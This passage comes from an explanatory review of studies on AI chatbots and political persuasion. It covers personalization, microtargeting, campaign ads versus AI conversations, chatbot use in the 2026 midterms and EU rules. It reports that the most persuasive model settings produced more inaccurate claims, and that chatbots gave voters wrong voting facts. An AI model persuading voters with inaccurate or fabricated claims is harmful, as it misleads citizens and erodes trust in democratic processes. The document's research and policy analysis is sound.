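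Giving people a lot of information worked best in these conversations. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points of extra persuasion. Prompts based on psychological theory did less well. One of them, which told the model to appeal to the person's core moral values, did worse than simply asking the model to be as persuasive as possible. This is some evidence against Teeny and Matz's argument that tailoring should draw on moral values instead of demographics, although an instruction to appeal to someone's values is weaker than a measured profile of them.

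The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The reward model lowered the open-source models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points. In the conversations that combined the most persuasive settings, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

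False claims do not seem to be the reason these models persuade. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. The inaccuracy looks like a by-product of making many claims.

### Conversations about candidates

The same week, Nature published *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, by Hause Lin and colleagues. Its authors include Rand and Berinsky from the 2023 team, according to the list Rand (2025) sent to his research group in *AI political persuasion papers in Nature+Science*. Lin was also an author of the Science study.

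More than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that favored either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that after about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. In experiments during the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the shifts were about 10 points. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

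None of these shifts measures the effect of personalization. In three of the experiments, everyone received answers personalized to political preferences they had provided, so there was no unpersonalized group to compare them with. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports that a post-hoc analysis of these experiments ranked personalization as the most effective persuasive strategy. A fourth experiment included a group without personalized answers and found no significant difference between the groups.

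The randomized comparison deserves more weight than a post-hoc analysis. A chatbot may personalize more when people say more about themselves, and people who open up to a chatbot may be easier to persuade anyway. In a post-hoc analysis, this difference between participants could look like an effect of personalization.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once the comparisons match. The 81.2% uses a human baseline, while the 0.43 points compares a model with personal data to a model without it. Salvi's corrected estimate for that second comparison is so imprecise that it may not disagree with the larger study at all. A standard formula turns a difference of *d* standard deviations into an odds ratio:

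ln(odds ratio) = *d* × π/√3

If attitudes on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, a gain of 0.43 points equals a *d* of about 0.014, or roughly 3% higher odds. Salvi's interval starts at -2.9%, so it includes this value.

The studies also differ in their tasks and outcomes. Participants in the debates had to argue a side, those in the British experiments only had to discuss an issue, and Lin and colleagues asked about candidates, about whom many voters had already made up their minds. Differences in personal data are a less promising explanation. The models in the British experiments often had participants' own reasons for their views, which should be more useful in an argument than six demographic facts, yet the measured benefit was smaller.

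*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) doesn't resolve this. It combined 12 estimates from seven studies and found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations), but only one estimate, from Salvi and colleagues, involves personalization. The search for studies also ended in May 2025, before the British results came out.

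Another problem with all of these comparisons is that a model without personal data can still learn about the person by talking to them. If someone opposes a housing policy because of traffic, a model with their written explanation has this information from the start, while a model without it may get it after one reply. Both can then argue about traffic. The 0.43 points therefore measure the value of having information in advance and provide little evidence about the value of adapting during the conversation.

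The British study gives a rough upper limit for the latter. Conversations were about 3 to 3.6 points more persuasive than static messages, and that difference includes everything else about a conversation, such as its length and the number of claims. One prompt had the model draw out the person's views before arguing, a technique known as deep canvassing, and was less persuasive than the basic prompt. Learning more about someone has a drawback if it takes up turns that the model could have used to present evidence.

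Later work by some of the same researchers also points to volume. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of personal data. Their AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points. When they limited it to about 50 words per message, at human writing speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it fell to zero (interval -1.7 to +1.6). The restricted AI still had as many turns, and so as many chances to respond to the person. If it were much better than skilled humans at reading people, we would expect it to keep some of its lead.

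### Experiments from 2026

Yazan and colleagues tested personalization directly. They gave 407 people a fictional plan for flood barriers, along with advice from experts, and had an assistant built on GPT-5.4 argue against the experts. For some participants, the assistant explained its points with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. This made it less persuasive than a neutral assistant that didn't personalize. A warm tone alone also reduced persuasion. Combining the two brought persuasion back to the neutral assistant's level, but not above it.

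The assistant used the same counterarguments with everyone, so personalization changed only how they were presented. It also revealed the tailoring by mentioning the person's background, which Hackenburg and Margetts had told GPT-4 never to do. The result is good evidence against that style of personalization, but it doesn't show whether a model could be more persuasive by choosing different arguments for different people.

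*Ψ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of persuasive dialogues, is more favorable to personalization. Models scored significantly higher on persuasion when they had access to the other party's full profile. But another model judged the dialogues, so the scores don't show that people would change their minds.

Some other recent experiments are relevant to AI persuasion but do not test personalization. Dalmiere and colleagues personalized the texts in every model condition and varied the training. Extra training on persuasive arguments made a small model more persuasive, while personalized texts from GPT-4 moved people no more than a neutral text did. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) varied the stance of a voice assistant and found that opinions shifted even when the model was not instructed to persuade.

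*Sensed but Not Told* is the most direct test of adaptation during a conversation, but also the smallest. Its 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In half of the conversations, the model received data on the participant's heart rate and pupil size after each turn. Participants moved toward the model's position in 53% of those conversations and 26% of the others. The average difference was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, with an interval from 0.06 to 1.07.

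That is a large effect from a tiny sample, and the sensor data may not have caused it. With sensing on, the model also had instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, which it didn't have with sensing off. It also asked fewer questions with sensing on, which could have changed how persuasive it was whether or not it read people correctly. Giving the model the same instructions with another person's heart rate would help separate these explanations.

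## How large is the risk to democratic politics?

The largest experiment on AI conversations found that personalization added less than half a percentage point to the persuasive effect. Researchers disagree about what this means for elections. Some take it as a sign that the fear of AI microtargeting is overblown. Others reply that small effects can decide close races when they reach millions of voters, or that the real danger is AI that can persuade people without using their personal data.

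In their public comments on their 2023 study, Berinsky and Wittenberg did not predict how microtargeting would affect an election. Berinsky told MIT News that people had speculated a great deal about the "promises and perils of microtargeting" for democracy, and that the study made it possible to evaluate its potential impact rigorously. Wittenberg made a narrower point: "It's important to understand not just whether microtargeting is effective, but also when." Her comment fits the study's results, in which the benefit of targeting differed greatly between two policies.

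Wittenberg does not appear to have taken a public position on AI persuasion since then. She is not an author of the Science or Nature papers on AI conversations, so their conclusions are those of her former co-authors. In 2025 work on labeling AI-generated media, she and her colleagues compared labels about how content was made with labels about the harm it could do. Her closest comments concern deepfakes, which many people expected to be uniquely persuasive because they are videos. Zimmerman reports that in experiments with more than 7,500 Americans, she and her co-authors found that people thought political videos were much more credible than transcripts of them, but were only slightly more likely to change their attitudes after watching.

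### From a survey effect to an electorate

Unlike voters, participants in a survey experiment have agreed to pay attention. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) therefore divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it.

A campaign wants to persuade an electorate of 1,000,000. It reaches 20% of them, and 10% of those pay attention, which leaves 20,000 people. If the message raises support among them by 5 percentage points, it moves 1,000 people. If personalization adds one more point, it moves another 200:

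1,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 1,000

1,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 200

If we use the 0.43 points from the British conversations instead of the invented one point, the campaign gains 86 extra people from personalization. This is a rough conversion, because that experiment measured average movement on a 100-point scale, not how many people changed sides. The campaign could also gain 200 people without any personal data by raising the share who pay attention from 10% to 12%. But if personalized messages hold people's attention better, this calculation understates their value.

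If all 200 people switch from one candidate to the other and everyone votes, the gap between the candidates changes by 400 votes, or 0.04 percentage points. Very few elections are that close. If all 1,200 switched, the gap would change by 0.24 points, about Trump's winning margin in Michigan in 2016.

### The case that personalization adds little

Rand told MIT News that targeting is "clearly not mind control", but he thought campaigns that don't use it may be giving up some persuasive power. He added that campaigns lack feedback, which makes targeting hard to improve.

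Helen Margetts has made a similar case about language models. In the University of Oxford's *Effectiveness of large language models in political microtargeting assessed in new study*, she said that leaders of big technology firms had made "grand claims" about microtargeting, and that the null result with GPT-4 went some way toward challenging them. In the interview *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), she said that her experiment had its participants' full attention, but that online a party competes for attention with everything else on the screen, and in general "people prefer shopping to politics". The large platforms also restrict the attributes that political advertisers can use.

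In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, the psychologist Tom Stafford reanalyzed data from Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky's study of personality-matched ads to compare personalization with other influences on persuasiveness. Ratings varied most between people, some of whom found all the ads more persuasive than others did. Differences between ads were smaller, but still much larger than the effect of personalization. A campaign would therefore gain more by finding a better ad than by tailoring a mediocre one to each reader.

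The better ad is hard to pick by instinct. Stafford cites research by David Broockman and colleagues in which campaign professionals were no better than the public at predicting which messages would persuade. This supports pretesting, which also gave the best single message its advantage over a naive strategy in 2023. But campaigns can combine pretesting with targeting, as the 2023 campaigns did, and on one policy targeting still improved considerably on the best single ad.

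### Small effects across many people

Simchon and colleagues accept that their effects are small but argue that they matter because AI can produce personalized ads for whole populations. They simulated 100,000 responses and estimated that matching ads to readers' personalities would persuade 2,490 more people, and that going from the worst match to the best would persuade 11,405 more. Fractions of a percentage point often decide elections, so effects of this size seem large enough to change a result.

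However, the simulation did not include voting, and it counted someone as persuaded when their rating of an ad passed 3, the midpoint of a five-point scale of perceived persuasiveness. A reader whose rating rose from 2.95 to 3.03 would count, even if their opinion of the policy or party had not changed.

A rough calculation shows where the number comes from. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) used similar ads and the same kind of scale. Its participants rated targeted ads 2.7 to 2.8 on average, and the reported figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.26. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, raising the average by 0.1 points moves about 3% of participants past the midpoint. In the 2024 study, a mismatch of one standard deviation, which is about the typical mismatch, lowered ratings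 of real campaign ads by 0.07 to 0.08 points. Removing that mismatch would move about 2,200 to 2,500 people in 100,000 past the midpoint, close to the published projection. For the ads that ChatGPT rewrote, the effect was 0.03 points, which gives about 900 people in 100,000.

The projection also assumes that all 100,000 people read the ad. In the invented electorate, only 20,000 of the 1,000,000 voters pay attention, so even the full 2.49% is about 500 people who rate an ad slightly above the midpoint instead of slightly below. The comparison is also with a moderately mismatched ad, not the best single ad for everyone.

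The stronger part of the argument is about cost. If a model can tailor an ad for almost nothing, even a tiny gain in persuasion is worth having, and Simchon and colleagues expect the benefits to go to whoever can deliver ads to very large populations. Rival campaigns can use the same tools, which would cancel some of the gain, but a rich campaign would still have an advantage over a poor one.

Carrella and colleagues then tested whether a warning would protect people. They showed British participants some ads that matched their openness to experience and some that did not. Half of the matching ads came with a popup. Later versions of the popup warned readers that the ad seemed to be written in a style tailored to appeal to them, probably because of psychological microtargeting. The figures below are points on the five-point scale.

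| Study | Participants | Advantage of targeted ads | Change when a warning appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 0.215 | -0.026 |
| 2a | 432 | 0.149 | -0.033 |
| 2b | 669 | 0.171 | -0.063 |

The warning had a statistically significant effect only in Study 2b, and Carrella and colleagues judged even that too small to matter. But they treated any change smaller than 0.126 points as practically zero, so in Study 2a a warning could have removed most of the 0.149-point advantage and still counted as ineffective. The estimates suggest that warnings removed between an eighth and just over a third of the advantage. This is better evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that warnings fail to eliminate the advantage, than for the claim that they do nothing.

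Participants also knew that the researchers had taken their personality scores from earlier surveys on the same platform. People object more when a company infers such traits from their behavior without asking, so a warning about covert profiling might work better. Some participants may have taken the popup as a recommendation, since it told them the ad suited them.

### Persuasive AI without personal data

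Others think the debate about personalization distracts from how persuasive the models already are. The strongest evidence for this view comes from *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which compared AI conversations with campaign ads in March 2026.

Their first experiment, in August 2025, had 12,988 participants and used Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. On immigration, participants talked to a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition, watched a 30-to-60-second video making the same case, or watched an unrelated video. On the minimum wage, the chatbot argued against an increase to $15 an hour. A technical fault replaced the minimum-wage ad with a blank page, so the researchers took the ad's effect from an earlier experiment and reweighted it to fit the new sample.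 Effects are percentage-point differences in the share of people who took the side the message argued for.

| Issue | AI conversation | Campaign ad |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 20.3 | 13.5 |
| Minimum wage | 13.6 | 5.9 (from the earlier experiment) |

The immigration result is more reliable than the minimum wage result because the researchers randomly assigned people to the ad or the chatbot. On immigration, the AI was about 50% more persuasive than the ad. On the minimum wage, it appears more than twice as persuasive after reweighting, but the ad's effect before reweighting was 9.7 points, which would make the AI about 40% more persuasive.

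A second experiment in November 2025, with 6,157 people and no ad group, tested newer models that argued against each participant's initial view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an effect of 18.7 points, GPT-5 15.6, Gemini 3 14.7 and Grok 4 11.8. Prompting the models to use facts and evidence, which worked well in the British study, had no overall advantage here. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points. What makes a model persuasive may therefore vary by model, which makes it harder to regulate any particular technique.

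Participants also spent more time with the AI than with the ad. In a typical conversation in the first experiment, the chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns, while the ad lasted a minute at most. Outside a survey, people are less likely to join a conversation than to watch a short video. Based on the immigration figures, the AI's lead disappears if a third fewer people join the conversation than watch the ad.

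Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports that AI and traditional methods were equally persuasive in the same group's earlier experiments. AI cost an estimated $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, but traditional methods were easier to scale up.

LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports the Science study's warning that post-training could concentrate power among those with privileged access to the technique, and that actors with little computing power could also use it to train persuasive models without a developer's safeguards. The study adds that long, information-dense conversations may be hard to bring about in real life.

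In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, doubts that the effects on elections will be large. Simon notes that researchers paid people to take part in these conversations, and expects voters to discount chatbots they distrust, as they already do with politicians and news media. Simon worries more that careless use of AI by governments and the media will erode trust in those institutions. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford welcomes the finding that models persuade with facts and arguments instead of psychological tricks. That finding is less reassuring because the most persuasive models in the British study were also among the least accurate.

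### What survey experiments miss

Field evidence mostly supports the skeptics' view that the effects are small. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, evaluated an $8.9 million digital campaign against Trump in 2020. Over eight months in five battleground states, voters in the treatment group saw an average of 754 ads each. The experiment ruled out all but a tiny effect on average turnout, with a confidence interval from -0.30 to +0.17 percentage points. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned toward Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned toward Trump. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that Russia's $150,000 of Facebook ads in 2016 could not plausibly have changed turnout enough to decide the election.

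A newer study of the 2016 election seems to point the other way. Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, used software to record the ads people saw on Facebook in the six weeks before the election, then matched these records to official turnout data. They looked for ads that discouraged voting, for example by calling for a boycott or giving false voting instructions. Non-White voters in minority counties of battleground states received the most. After adjusting for 35 characteristics, they found turnout of 65.89% among people who had seen such ads and 67.75% among those who had not, a gap of 1.86 points. In the most heavily targeted group, the gap was 17.3 points.

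Kim and colleagues say a 1.86-point drop amounts to about 4.7 million votes. That is roughly 1.86% of all American adults, so the figure appears to assume every adult saw a suppression ad. The gap is also uncertain because exposure to the ads was not randomized. It was no longer significant when the researchers compared exposed people only with those who had seen other political ads, or only with those who had seen no political ads. The 17.3-point gap comes from a small subgroup and is hard to reconcile with a randomized campaign in which hundreds of ads per person moved turnout by a few tenths of a point. However, an ad that gives false voting instructions may work differently from one that criticizes a candidate.

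Even if the ads kept few people at home, they used targeting in a way that the persuasion experiments don't test. The sponsor wanted to reduce turnout, not change attitudes. It didn't have to match the boycott message to each reader's psychology, only show it to Black voters and hide it from everyone else. Personal data can therefore help a campaign do harm even when it doesn't make a message more persuasive.

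### AI persuasion in the 2026 midterms

A growing number of campaigns used AI chatbots to text voters in the American midterm elections of November 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes one such campaign, that of Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia who calls himself "personally pretty against AI". These campaigns' chatbots could hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters cared about and, in some cases, try to change their minds.

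Those records could weaken Rand's point about missing feedback. A campaign that texts with thousands of voters learns which arguments get sympathetic replies and can use this to choose its next message, although such replies are a poor guide to how people vote.

Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) cites a Washington Post finding that 39 congressional candidates reported paying for OpenAI subscriptions, despite the limits that leading AI companies place on campaign use. A subscription alone doesn't show whether a campaign used it to write ads or to plan meetings.

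Voters also went to chatbots themselves. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) found people using AI to research their ballots and even to choose candidates. On the eve of the election, McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported that chatbots gave wrong facts about voting and recommended candidates. Campaigns responded by trying to influence the answers. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a group that recruits liberal candidates, said candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them.

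Voters who ask a chatbot for advice are already paying attention, so the share who pay attention, 10% in the hypothetical example, would be close to 100% among them. The survey results on AI conversations are most likely to carry over to real life in this situation. None of these reports measures how many votes changed.

### What each view implies for the rules

Margetts said in 2024 that the use of technology to target voters was mostly unregulated and left to the platforms. The European Union has since gone further than most with its regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025. Campaigns may use personal data to target online political ads only if they collected it from the person directly and have their explicit, separate consent. Profiling that uses sensitive data, such as political opinions, ethnicity or religion,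 is illegal even with consent. Ads must carry a label that names the sponsor and says whether they are targeted. Google and Meta stopped running political ads in the EU rather than adapt to the rules.

If personalization adds little, limits on personal data protect privacy more than elections. But in the 2023 results, a campaign got all the measured benefit of targeting from one attribute, so a rule against large, detailed profiles would leave that benefit intact. The EU's ban on profiling by political opinion could remove much of it, since party is one of the most obvious attributes. Campaigns could still target by age or gender with consent.

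People who fear small effects at scale have more reason to support such limits than to rely on disclosure. Carrella and colleagues see their results as a problem for laws that depend on transparency, such as the EU's AI Act. Labels that reveal AI authorship may not help much either. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, an experiment with 1,601 Americans, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) found that people who knew a message came from AI were no less persuaded by it. Disclosure can still be useful even if labels don't change readers' minds, because public records of who paid for an ad and whom it targeted would let journalists and opponents find a hidden boycott campaign.

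Neither kind of rule does much to limit a chatbot that persuades without personal data. A campaign's own chatbot would plausibly count as political advertising under the EU regulation, but a general assistant that answers a voter's question probably would not. For those who see persuasive AI as the main risk, rules have to govern how models behave by requiring tests of persuasiveness and accuracy before release, limiting covert political instructions, and giving outside auditors access. Lewandowsky, who co-wrote the projection about personalized ads, asked in Scientific American how anyone could detect a model designed around an anti-democratic ideology.

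Voluntary limits do not look sufficient. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbots never refused to persuade, and in the second they refused in only one conversation. A blanket refusal to argue for a policy position would block legitimate uses, such as a student asking for the best case against a minimum-wage increase. A workable rule would therefore have to depend on who is directing the model and whether the voter knows who that is.
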